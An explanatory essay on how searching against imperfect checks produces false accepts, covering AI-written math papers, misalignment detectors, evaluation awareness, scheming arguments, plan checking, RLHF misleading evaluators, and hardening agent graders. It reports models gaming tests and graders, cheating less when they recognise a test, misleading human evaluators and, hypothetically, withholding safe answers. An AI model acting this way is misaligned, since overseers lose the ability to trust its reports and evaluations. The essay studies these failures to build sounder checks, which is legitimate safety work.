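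Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. A mathematician who trusts the software doesn't have to check these arguments line by line, but somebody still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original question. That can be harder for research than for competition problems. As Feng and colleagues note, only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean, so a translator may have to write new definitions and can make mistakes in those too. A Lean proof also doesn't show that a result is new or important.

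The other 58% depend on people reading the proofs. One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A complete Lean proof would have exposed this invalid step. Infobae's November report credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI.

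OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Some changes repaired proofs, but others corrected claims or clarified hypotheses, the parts a proof checker takes as given. The reports don't establish whether any of these manuscripts had Lean proofs, so they don't show how often the formal statements were wrong.

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. That is well below the overall 42%, so the share of results with Lean proofs may differ a lot between fields. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

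Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Building a table like the one for the Erdős problems would require both that list and a count of the answers that passed OpenAI's checks but turned out to be wrong or to miss the question.

Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that the model had probably posed some of the questions itself, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, there was no earlier question for those formal statements to misstate, but a reader still has to decide whether the theorems are worth knowing.

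## Choosing plans and AI systems by a safety test

The candidates in a search can also be whole AI systems. Each training run produces a model, a safety test accepts or rejects it, and the developer deploys a model that passed. The intent is that the model is *aligned* (roughly, that it tries to do what its developers want). Developers can't observe this directly, so the test has to rely on the model's behavior or on signs inside it.

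In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), mattmacdermott compares two ways of using such a test. He supposes a developer has a list of training ideas, and a random idea from it produces an aligned model 10% of the time. The test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. It is also easy to get around, because a small change to any failing model's parameters makes it pass without affecting whether it is aligned.

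A developer who saves the test for the end of training, discards each model that fails and tries another random idea is doing first-pass search. Out of 1,000 runs, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned models would pass, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. The developer needs 5.6 runs on average to get a model that passes.

The developer could instead train against the test by adding a penalty for failing it. Training might then change each misaligned model just enough to pass. All 1,000 models would pass but only 100 would be aligned, so the chance that a passing model is aligned would return to 10%. The 50% follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule, but the 10% is a guess about what training would do, and mattmacdermott presents it as one.

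He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give £1,000,000 to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence into French, and the first person who succeeds does speak French. Bob announces the sentence on a poster, so the first passer-by looks up the translation and takes the money.

He advises using misalignment detectors for validation and never for training. He admits that real validation isn't purely random, since developers use earlier results to decide what to try next. This makes validation an adaptive search, though it uses far fewer verdicts than reinforcement learning.

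### What the 50% depends on

The result is sensitive to both the base rate and the test. If only 1% of runs produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned. mattmacdermott gives this example himself and agrees that things would look bleak in that case.

The calculation is also valid only if the runs are independent. One commenter expected the ideas to succeed or fail together, because alignment might turn out to be easy or hard in general. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. The average base rate is still 10%, but each failure is now evidence that nothing on the list works.

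| Failed runs before the first pass | Chance of alignment, independent runs | Chance of alignment, all ideas work or none does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.2% |

A developer who kept retraining until a model passed would end up with an aligned model 10% of the time, the same rate as with no test. In a milder case, there is a 50% chance that each idea has a 20% chance of working and a 50% chance that none can work. Retraining until a model passes then produces an aligned model 35% of the time. Long searches accumulate false accepts on hard problems for the same reason, but here the developer has only one problem and doesn't know how hard it is.

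*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to mattmacdermott, argues that correlation between attempts is very likely, because successive runs may differ only in a few settings and even very different ideas tend to come from the same group of people.

The reply's main objection is that training against a test can also change the base rate of aligned models, which affects the odds that a passing model is aligned as much as the test does. If the training made the test worthless but raised the base rate from 10% to 60%, a passing model would be aligned 60% of the time, which is better than 50%.

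The reply suggests how this might happen. Early in training, a model may be too weak to fake good behaviour, so a penalty could change its goals. Later, the same penalty might only teach it to fake. The post gives no measurements, so this is only a possibility.

At the reply's figure of $10 billion per run, 5.6 runs would cost about $56 billion. A developer who could afford only two runs would get a passing model about a third of the time, and otherwise would have to stop or deploy a model that failed. The reply also recommends using failed runs to find out which training ideas are bad, instead of just trying again.

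Researchers could use detectors in a similar way. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* suggests studying ways to remove misalignment by iterating, or even training, against a detector. It says this is more useful the more robust the detector is. With a weak detector, a drop in detected misalignment might only mean that the models had stopped showing the signs it detects.

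### Models that recognise the test

The test's 10% false-accept rate is an average over misaligned models, and it may be much higher for the most capable ones. A capable model might work out that it is being tested, behave well until the test is over, and behave differently once deployed. Suppose every misaligned model that recognises the test passes it, while the others still pass 10% of the time:

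| Misaligned models that recognise the test | False-accept rate f | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 19% | 34% |
| 50% | 55% | 15% |
| 90% | 91% | 10% |

In the last row, passing the test is no longer evidence of alignment. A developer who had measured f on weaker models would expect the result in the first row.

Models' ability to recognise tests, called *evaluation awareness*, seems to be growing. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use. The chance that a model would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 76% to 89% across the models, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model they tried from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google was the most accurate in its family.

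That experiment asked the models directly, so it doesn't show how often they would think, without being asked, that they were being tested. The results also depended on the wording of the question and the choice of real conversations, because records written by Claude models looked less like tests to every judge. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had found accuracies of up to 83%, but on a different set of records, so comparing the two results doesn't directly measure progress.

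In 2025, developers were having trouble with models recognising tests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. Willison (2025) recorded that in October Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised the scenarios. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator later declined to give a verdict on another frontier model's alignment for the same reason.

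OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. Apollo had only three days to test the model and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

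One of OpenAI's tests shows why such results are hard to interpret. It gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted an easier, unauthorised target nearby. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the scenario is contrived and that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. OpenAI says most of this reasoning seemed to be about whether the task was deliberately impossible.

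A simulation built from real work gives somewhat better evidence. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The reduction was 57% when OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model had mentioned being tested, so stated awareness of testing doesn't explain the improvement, although unstated awareness still might.

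### Does recognising a test improve behaviour?

A model that recognises a test can behave no differently, or it can behave worse, for example because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test with how they responded to similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test.

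Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had success rates 10 to 37 percentage points lower in the test than in real use. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 23% of real ones. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material.

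Those differences could have arisen because harder cases led to wrong guesses, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed the instructions. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling it the correct purpose of the test substantially improved its behaviour, and telling it the wrong purpose made its behaviour substantially worse. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, but the experiment shows that a model's beliefs about a test's purpose can affect its behaviour more than recognising that it is being tested.

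These models did worse when tested, so the test's errors would mostly be false rejects. An experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 found the more dangerous pattern, in which a model behaves better when tested, so the test could accept a model that misbehaves in use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, and sometimes added a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. That sentence reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the previous version's only from 57% to 53%.

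peralice calls the result very tentative, as it came from a couple of days' work on one environment. Fable 5.2 also seemed to cheat about as much as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on an ordinary programming task with a weak grader, even though it cheated much less on tasks built as traps. A developer who used only the traps would have overestimated the improvement.

Larger models don't always adjust their behaviour more. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes an experiment in which ten models followed a rule 5 to 50 percentage points more often when told they might be monitored. The increase was largest in a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, at more than twice that of the much larger Mistral Large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that recognising a test and acting on that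 recognition are abilities that vary independently.

None of these experiments measures the false-accept rate directly, because nobody has a representative set of models known to be misaligned. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that the meaning of a 97% pass rate depends heavily on whether the test catches 60% or 99% of misaligned behaviour. If aligned models always passed, a pass would multiply the odds that a model is aligned by 2.5 at the 60% catch rate and by 100 at the 99% rate.

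### How often training produces a misaligned model

Nobody knows the base rate either. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* considers models that behave well in training to gain power later, which he calls scheming. Such a model could have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well in training would help with many of them, while an aligned model needs a much more specific goal. Many more scheming goals than aligned ones therefore fit good training behaviour, which seems to make scheming more likely.

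Carlsmith argues that because a model could end up scheming in many ways, the possibility is worth taking seriously unless something in training rules it out. This looser version of the argument doesn't assume that every goal is equally likely. He estimated about a 25% chance of scheming in goal-directed models that are capable of it and trained with ordinary methods.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never learn anything general. Suppose a network learns a yes-or-no rule over 1,024 possible inputs and sees the right answer for 900 of them. Those answers fit 2^124 rules, and only one of these is right on all 124 remaining inputs. A rule chosen from them at random would be right on about half of the remaining inputs, yet real networks often do far better on inputs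 they haven't seen. Belrose and Pope concluded that counting possible goals doesn't help predict which ones training finds, and put the chance of scheming arising by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

The dispute is about search order. The count would settle it if training drew at random from all the goals that fit, but training is more likely to find some solutions than others, just as Prophet tried likely patches first. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that the argument should be based on counting a network's parameter settings, not rules. Simple rules correspond to more settings, so this count can explain why networks generalise. But nobody knows how many settings correspond to scheming goals and how many to aligned ones.

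Belrose and Pope's comparison weakens the argument for a high rate of scheming, but it isn't good evidence for a rate as low as 0.1%. A network that has memorised its training data does badly on new inputs of the same kind, whereas a scheming model would do well on them, so good performance on those inputs wouldn't show that training had avoided scheming.

A safety test narrows this disagreement only if schemers sometimes fail it. With mattmacdermott's error rates, a pass would lower Carlsmith's estimate of the chance of scheming from 25% to about 4%, and Belrose and Pope's from 0.1% to about 0.01%. If schemers always passed and other models passed 90% of the time, a pass would raise the estimates slightly, to about 27% and 0.11%.

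### Is checking a plan easier than making one?

People could also judge an AI system's proposals instead of the system itself. For example, an AI might design a medicine or plan a research programme, and a person would approve the plan before anyone carried it out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that people can't make a much more capable planner safe by checking its plans. He reasons that its plans are useful because it knows things people don't, which also keeps people from working out all the consequences of those plans. He adds that you couldn't be sure of catching every trick even in the plans of a hostile human as clever as you are. In his view, no plan is both powerful enough to protect the world from dangerous AI and simple enough for people to check.

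Paul Christiano disagreed in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, published the same month. In his experience, checking research and development work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. People can recognise good ideas they wouldn't have had themselves, so he argued that AI systems could contribute a lot to alignment research before anyone had to trust them with more dangerous tasks.

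John Wentworth objected that people often fail to notice serious flaws in things they use every day. His example was the single-hose portable air conditioner, which blows air out of the house and so draws warm air in from outside. Buyers feel the cold air from the machine and leave good reviews, without noticing the warm air coming in elsewhere. The two men later argued about how much efficiency this design loses. Wentworth also argues that people hiring for a job they can't do themselves are often bad at telling which expert can do it.

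Both positions fit some of the evidence from software and mathematics. For example, checking a Lean proof is far easier than finding one, but the theorem it proves can still differ from the one intended. Checking is easy when the checker knows every property that matters and can test each one. An ambitious plan has many effects that nobody has thought to check, and a hostile planner needs only one of them to be harmful.

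Christiano's case is stronger for work that people can check in small pieces, such as a proof or a short program. Being able to check that work doesn't mean they could tell whether to approve a plan to reorganise the world economy. Yudkowsky's argument covers powerful plans like that one, and doesn't rule out getting useful work from weaker systems or on narrower tasks.

### Learning to persuade the evaluator

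Human judgement is also a check that a model can learn to satisfy during training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers approved by people or by models trained to predict people's judgements. One model answered questions about long passages and another wrote programs. Human evaluators had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each answer was right.

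Training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks, although nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The evaluators' false-accept rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programs.

Researchers who later reviewed the paper's code reported major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one experiment, they no longer found evidence for the original claim. The paper is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training on human approval has this effect, although the models that learned to fool automated judges show that the mechanism is possible. The experiments also used small models and evaluators with little time, so their numbers wouldn't carry over to expert reviewers of current systems.

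### Making an untrusted system choose at random

Relying on even a fairly good check is dangerous if an opponent chooses which passing candidate the user gets. Suppose a trillion possible plans pass the check and only 1,000 of them are harmful. A plan chosen at random from those that pass would almost certainly be safe, but a powerful AI system trying to cause harm could propose one of the 1,000.

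*How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) suggests a way to remove most of that choice. The user picks a rule at random that assigns every possible answer a number from 0 to m − 1, then accepts only answers that pass the original check and are assigned 0. The user can draw the rule from a standard family of *hash functions*, which turn text into numbers with little computation.

Let S be the number of answers that pass the original check and D the number of those that are dangerous. Each dangerous answer has a 1/m chance of getting the number 0. Adding these chances together gives the upper bound on the first line below. The other bound comes from how much the number of surviving answers can vary:

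```
chance that any dangerous answer survives ≤ D / m
chance that no passing answer survives < m / S
```

If S is a trillion, D is 1,000 and m is a billion, about 1,000 answers survive. The system can choose any of them, but the chance that even one is dangerous is at most one in a million. The chance that nothing survives is below one in 1,000. As m approaches S, only about one answer survives, so the result is close to choosing a passing answer at random, as a quantilizer does.

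The drawback is that the system has to find an answer a billion times rarer than before. The user must also be able to check that answer, so Fischer agrees that the method is useful only when checking an answer is easier than producing one. He calls it a last resort and would prefer that nobody built such a system.

The bound doesn't help if dangerous answers are common. The writer Gwern Branwen made this objection in the discussion below the post, with the example of a plan for curing cancer that never mentions changing a database's default password. Nothing in the plan is malicious, but hackers get in and copy the AI system. Plans can leave out a necessary precaution in many ways, so D may be large. If 1% of the trillion passing plans had such a flaw, about ten of the 1,000 survivors would have it, and a hostile system could pick one of those. Even a random choice would be dangerous 1%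 of the time.

Fischer replied that ordinary security can deal with accidents like this one, and that removing deliberate sabotage would still be very useful. He also limits the method to goals modest enough that most ways of achieving them are safe. Another commenter doubted that any plan to change the world decisively could meet this condition, because most such plans involve technology that could also take over the world.

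Even for a modest goal, the user has to choose m without knowing S or D. If the system returns nothing, the user may assume that m was too high and lower it. A hostile system could exploit this by withholding safe answers until m was low enough for a dangerous one to survive. In the example with 1,000 dangerous answers, about one would survive once m had fallen to 1,000. Fischer suggests comparing several different systems to see whether one is withholding answers, but notes that this would fail if they all followed the same strategy.

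## Making a check hold up under search

A pass is stronger evidence if the search finished before anyone chose the tests. The difference is easy to calculate for Freivalds' test, a fast way to check a matrix product.

### Drawing the tests last

Rūsiņš Freivalds published the test in 1977. Suppose somebody claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. Multiplying them out in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. The test multiplies by a vector instead:

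```
draw r, a list of n random zeros and ones
compute A × (B × r) and C × r
accept C if the two results are equal
```

This takes about 3n² multiplications. For n = 1,000, that is 3 million instead of a billion. A correct product always passes, so t = 1.

If C is wrong, D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. C passes only if every entry of D × r is zero. Changing the jth entry of r from 0 to 1, with the others fixed, changes the ith entry of D × r by a nonzero amount. At most one of the two values makes the ith entry of D × r zero, so a wrong product passes at most half the time. With k independent vectors, it passes with probability at most 2^−k, which is about one in a million for k = 20.

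Suppose somebody draws 20 vectors once and uses them to check 2^30 wrong products, about a billion. On average, up to 2^30 × 2^−20 = 1,024 of these will be falsely accepted. Someone who knows the vectors can, without searching, construct a wrong product that passes. If n is above 20, some nonzero row gives zero when multiplied by each of the 20 vectors, and adding it to any row of the correct product gives a wrong product that passes every time.

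If the user draws 20 new vectors after the search has picked its candidate, a wrong product again has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing, no matter how the search found it or how many others it tried. This works only if the user tests just the final candidate this way. If the user drew new vectors for each of the billion wrong products, about 1,000 would again get through.

The remedy is easy to apply here because random vectors take almost no work to generate and cause no false rejects. A programmer who has a slow but trusted version of a function can do something similar by running both versions on new random inputs and comparing the results. For most software issues, however, a person or a language model has to write each new test. New tests also help only if they can reveal the mistake, and more lists of whole numbers would still not reveal the `int` bug.

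### Grinding in cryptographic proofs

Cryptographers face the same problem with proofs that a computation was done correctly. In an interactive proof, the prover first commits to some data, the verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover answers it. A prover with a false claim can answer only a few of the possible challenges, and it has to commit before it sees the challenge.

Many systems use the Fiat-Shamir heuristic to avoid the conversation between prover and verifier. *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* describes the prover running a copy of the verifier. The prover hashes its commitment together with the statement it wants to prove, uses the output as the challenge, computes its answer and publishes everything. As *State of the Art Report* (2023) explains, the verifier then doesn't need to send any messages.

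The prover still has to choose a commitment before it can compute the challenge. If it can't answer that challenge, it can privately try another commitment, using only computing time. This is called *grinding*. If a false proof succeeds once in 2^32 attempts, a prover making ten million attempts per second would need about seven minutes on average. A verifier who sent each challenge would have become suspicious after a few failures.

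Designers deal with this by making the chance per attempt so small that no feasible number of attempts is enough. If that chance is one in 2^128, the same prover would need about 10^24 years. This estimate assumes that the hash function behaves like a random one. *State of the Art Report* notes that some schemes are secure with an ideal random function but insecure with any real hash function.

A coding agent that can run its tests any number of times is in much the same position as the grinding prover. Software tests rarely have an error rate near 2^−128, so limiting attempts or withholding some tests is more realistic.

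### Adding a second check

Requiring a candidate to pass a second check lowers f, but how much depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes. With a base rate of 1% and a first check with t = 1 and f = 0.1, the precision is 9%. The table shows the effect of adding a second check that also accepts every good candidate.

| Second check | Combined f | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 9% |
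| Accepts a tenth of the first check's false accepts | 1% | 50% |
| Accepts half of them | 5% | 17% |
| Accepts all of them | 10% | 9% |

The second row corresponds to independent checks with f = 0.1. In the third row, further checks might not help either. If the same 5% of bad candidates passed every check, precision would not exceed 17%, however many checks the user added.

Requiring a candidate to pass several checks increases false rejects. If each of five checks independently accepts 90% of good candidates, only 59% of good ones pass all five. False rejects may also be concentrated where good candidates are scarcest. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 49% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

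A user could reduce false rejects by accepting a candidate that passes either of two checks, but this raises f. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Accepting answers that pass either check would recover some of the right answers that the rule-based checker rejected, but it would raise f from zero to 33.6%.

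### When a majority vote makes things worse

A language-model judge can give different verdicts on the same answer, so a user might ask several times, or ask several judges, and go with the majority. Iyengar worked out when this lowers precision. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true-accept and false-accept rates of a single call, and T_k and F_k the rates for the majority of k calls, where k is odd. When there are enough draws that something nearly always passes, voting makes the returned answers less reliable exactly when:

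```
F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁
```

Voting hurts if it increases the acceptance of bad candidates by a larger factor than the acceptance of good ones. This can happen because voting pushes an answer's chance of acceptance up if most calls accept it and down if most reject it. An answer that 75% of calls accept is almost certain to win a large vote, and one that 5% accept is almost certain to lose.

In Iyengar's example, 60% of wrong answers are each accepted by three calls in four, and the other 40% by one call in twenty. Every call accepts the same 90% of right answers and rejects the other 10%. The base rate is 40%.

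| | One call | Majority of very many calls |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 47% | 60% |
| Precision | 56% | 50% |

A higher false-accept rate doesn't by itself make voting harmful. If 60% of calls accepted each right answer, voting would raise the true-accept rate from 60% to 100%. Precision would then rise from 46% to 53%, even with the higher false-accept rate.

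Iyengar tested this on the verdicts of eight language-model judges, treating each call as going to one of them at random. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate by a relative 5.2% for wrong answers and 2.6% for right ones. The precision ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but its average hardly changed. The measured success rate changed by at most 0.3 points, so the extra calls didn't help there but did little harm.

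The judges made many of the same mistakes. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had erred independently at the same average rate, that share would have been only about 15%. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which nine leading judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

Voting worked better on GPQA's science questions, where nine calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than one call, and slightly more right ones. With 64 candidates per question, voting raised the success rate by 4.8 points, but it took eight more calls per candidate. When Iyengar counted each call the same as generating an answer, always using nine calls was 3.8 points worse on average than the best use of the same budget, while always using one call was 2.6 points worse.

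### Turning counterexamples into tests

Once caught, a false accept can be used to improve the check. Programmers do this by hand when they add a test for each bug that users report. *Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS) does it automatically. It needs a specification of what the program must do on any input, and a checker that can find an input on which a program violates it.

```
examples = one or more inputs
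repeat:
    c = a program that meets the specification on every example
    if there is no such program: return nothing
    x = an input on which c breaks the specification
    if there is no such input: return c
    add x to examples
```

Take again the problem of finding the lower end of a range from a to b after multiplying the range by c. A run might go as follows:

| Round | Program proposed | Counterexample |
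|---|---|---|
| 1 | −b | 8 to 11, times −2: returns −11 instead of −22 |
| 2 | b × c | 8 to 11, times 2: returns 22 instead of 16 |
| 3 | the smaller of a × c and b × c | none |

The run starts with the range from 8 to 11 multiplied by −1, and −b gives the correct result for that input. The first counterexample rules out −b, and the second rules out b × c, which is correct only when c is negative or zero. The third program is correct for every input.

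In *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020), the checker is a solver that looks for an input on which the program violates the specification. If the solver proves that none exists, the program is correct on every input, so f is zero with respect to the specification. This requires writing the specification and running the solver. Some solver-based methods also fail to verify certain correct programs, which adds false rejects.

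The loop is often fast because each counterexample removes every program that fails on that input. If each one removed half of the remaining programs, a million programs would take about 20 rounds. But Solar-Lezama gives a tiny problem on which the loop fails badly. The task is to choose a constant k so that x never equals y + k. No constant works, because x can always be y + k, but each counterexample rules out only one constant, so the search can always propose another. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) gives the general rule that the loop is guaranteed to find a correct program if there are finitely many candidates and at least one is correct, but may never finish if there are infinitely many.

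The specification can also be wrong. Solar-Lezama shows how hard it is to specify sorting, using the list 3, 2, 4, 2, 1:

- If the output only has to be in order, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 is acceptable.
- If every number in the output must also come from the input, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 is acceptable.
- If every number in the input must appear in the output as well, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 is still acceptable.

Each wrong output shows the programmer what to add to the specification, but the checker can't detect the mistake because the output satisfies the specification. Solar-Lezama suggests combining the specification with concrete examples. One example of a correctly sorted list with a repeated number may be enough to rule out the last mistake.

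*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) points out that the checker can search for counterexamples without being able to prove a program correct. The loop then stops when the search finds none, and the program it returns may be a false accept that a better search would have caught.

### Hardening the checks for AI agents

The checks used for AI agents rarely have a formal specification, so developers have to search for faults in them. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first asked three models to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without doing the work. The models succeeded on 409 of the tasks (22%), and some tasks had several unrelated weaknesses. The team then used copies of a single language model both to attack checks and to repair them.

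The method starts by moving the check to a separate environment that receives only the agent's expected output files. It then goes through up to 15 rounds:

1. An attacking model, which can read the check's code, gets three attempts to earn full marks without doing the task.
2. If a judge confirms that an attempt succeeded by cheating, a repairing model changes the check or the list of files it receives.
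3. A reviewer looks for changes to what the task requires, stored legitimate solutions have to pass again, and a new agent has to solve the task without seeing the check.
4. If the repair passes all of this, the next attack targets the repaired check. Otherwise, the repairing model tries again.

The researchers mostly used GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model, for the attacks and the repairs, and then had stronger models attack the result. The table gives the success rates of Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, with three attempts per task. In "honest attempts", the researchers asked it to do the task properly.

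| Version of the check | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed without its code | Attacks that succeed with its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 70% | 99% |
| Moved to a separate environment | 94% | 30% | 96% |
| After 2 rounds | 93% | 18% | 77% |
| After 5 rounds | 92% | 13% | 73% |
| After 15 rounds | 91% | 12% | 63% |

Against attackers who couldn't read the code, most of the benefit came from the separate environment and the first few rounds. Attackers who could read it still succeeded in 63% of attempts after 15 rounds, and on 72% of tasks they succeeded in at least one of three attempts. On two other sets of tasks, the corresponding success rates after hardening were 74% and 81%.

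Because the researchers had asked the model to cheat, these rates are closer to what a determined search could achieve and don't estimate f for ordinary use. A few failed attacks are also weak evidence that a flaw is gone. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, three attempts would all fail about half the time.

Alternating attacks and repairs was more effective than collecting attacks first and repairing the check once at the end. With the same safeguards on repairs, Opus 5 still had an 83% success rate against the single-repair version when it could read the code. That version cost about a sixth as much, so these results don't show which method would work better for the same money. Repetition can help because a weakness may become worth attacking only after an earlier one is fixed. In one task, an early repair kept submissions from replacing the tests, but the next attacks interfered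 with the software that the tests relied on. Later attacks tried to produce the expected answers without solving the problem.

Another task asked for a program that would do a numerical calculation faster. After several repairs, the attacker did the calculation once and reused the answer, which worked because every timed run had the same input. The repairing model gave each run a new input, and the next three attacks failed. This is the same remedy as drawing new vectors in Freivalds' test.

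How well hardening worked depended heavily on whether the attacking model in the loop could read the check's code. When it couldn't, Opus 5 with full access still succeeded 91% of the time after hardening. A developer who wants a check to hold up against a stronger system should therefore give the weaker system testing it as much information as possible.

Without any of the safeguards on repairs, the attack success rate fell slightly further, to 57%, but the pass rate for honest attempts dropped from 91% to 71%. Replaying old solutions seems to have been the most useful safeguard, since removing it alone lowered the honest pass rate to 88%, while removing either of the others made almost no difference. Still, the new solver caught at least one bad repair that all 11 stored solutions had missed. That repair excluded a file that a different legitimate solution needed. Zeng and colleagues didn't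 judge whether the honest attempts that passed were correct and counted them all as successes, so some of the small losses elsewhere may have been false accepts that the repairs correctly removed.

Hardening cost about $1.50 per task on Terminal Bench and $4.40 for the numerical programs, not counting some of the review and judging. The researchers didn't train a model against the hardened checks. A training run would make far more attempts than their attackers did and could reinforce any that worked.

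### Fewer draws and better candidates

Limiting the number of draws gives the check fewer chances to make a mistake without changing the check. With N draws, the chance of returning a false accept is at most N × f. If f is 1%, a user who wants to keep that chance to at most 5% can allow five draws.

Capping the number of draws limits how often the user gets a wrong answer, but on a single problem it doesn't make an accepted answer more reliable. With a base rate of 1% and t = 1, five draws return a good candidate 4.8% of the time, a bad one 4.8% of the time and nothing 90% of the time. Precision is 50%, the same as without a cap. Across a mixed set of problems, a cap does improve precision, which is why Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of draws was often small.

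How strict a check should be also depends on the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar's planning method used no filter when the agent had one attempt per issue, a lenient filter with two attempts, and a stricter filter with four or more. With more attempts, the search can reject some good patches and still find another.

Stopping early saves draws that the user could spend on unsolved problems. Iyengar simulated this on CodeContests, where the tests rarely accept wrong programs, and the success rate rose by 0.56 percentage points. With a weaker check, the extra draws would go to the problems that produce the most false accepts.

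Caps and strict checks both make a search more likely to return nothing, which most benchmarks count as a failure. Suppose one system answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another answers 60 and gets 55 right. The first scores higher. But if each wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the first system's net value is 60 − 40 = 20 and the second's is 55 − 5 = 50. Returning nothing also has a downside, because the problem stays unsolved unless someone else solves it.

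A better generator raises the base rate, which can help as much as a second check. With t = 1 and f = 0.1, raising the base rate from 1% to 10% raises precision from 9% to 53%. It also shortens the search, whereas a second check would lengthen it. But f may change with the generator. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak generator and only 17% of those from a stronger one, so f rose from 32% to 83%. If t stayed constant and the weak generator was right 30% of the time, the stronger one would need to be right 53% of the time to keep the same precision.

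### Keeping one check in reserve

A developer can also hide one check from the search and use it only on the final candidate. Because the search never receives this check's verdicts, it can't adapt to them, and the check keeps its original error rates for the kind of candidate the search returns. Those rates may still be worse than the ones the developer measured on ordinary candidates, particularly if the two checks share weaknesses. For example, a model that has learned to fool one language-model judge may well fool another.

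Suppose the reserved check accepts 90% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones, and its errors are independent of the first check's. If half the candidates that reach it are good, 95% of those that pass are good. If the search exploits the first check so thoroughly that only 1% of the candidates that reach the reserved check are good, only 15% of those that pass are good, and the reserved check rejects 94% of what it receives. The high rejection rate would reveal that something was wrong with the search, but a candidate that passed would probably still be bad.

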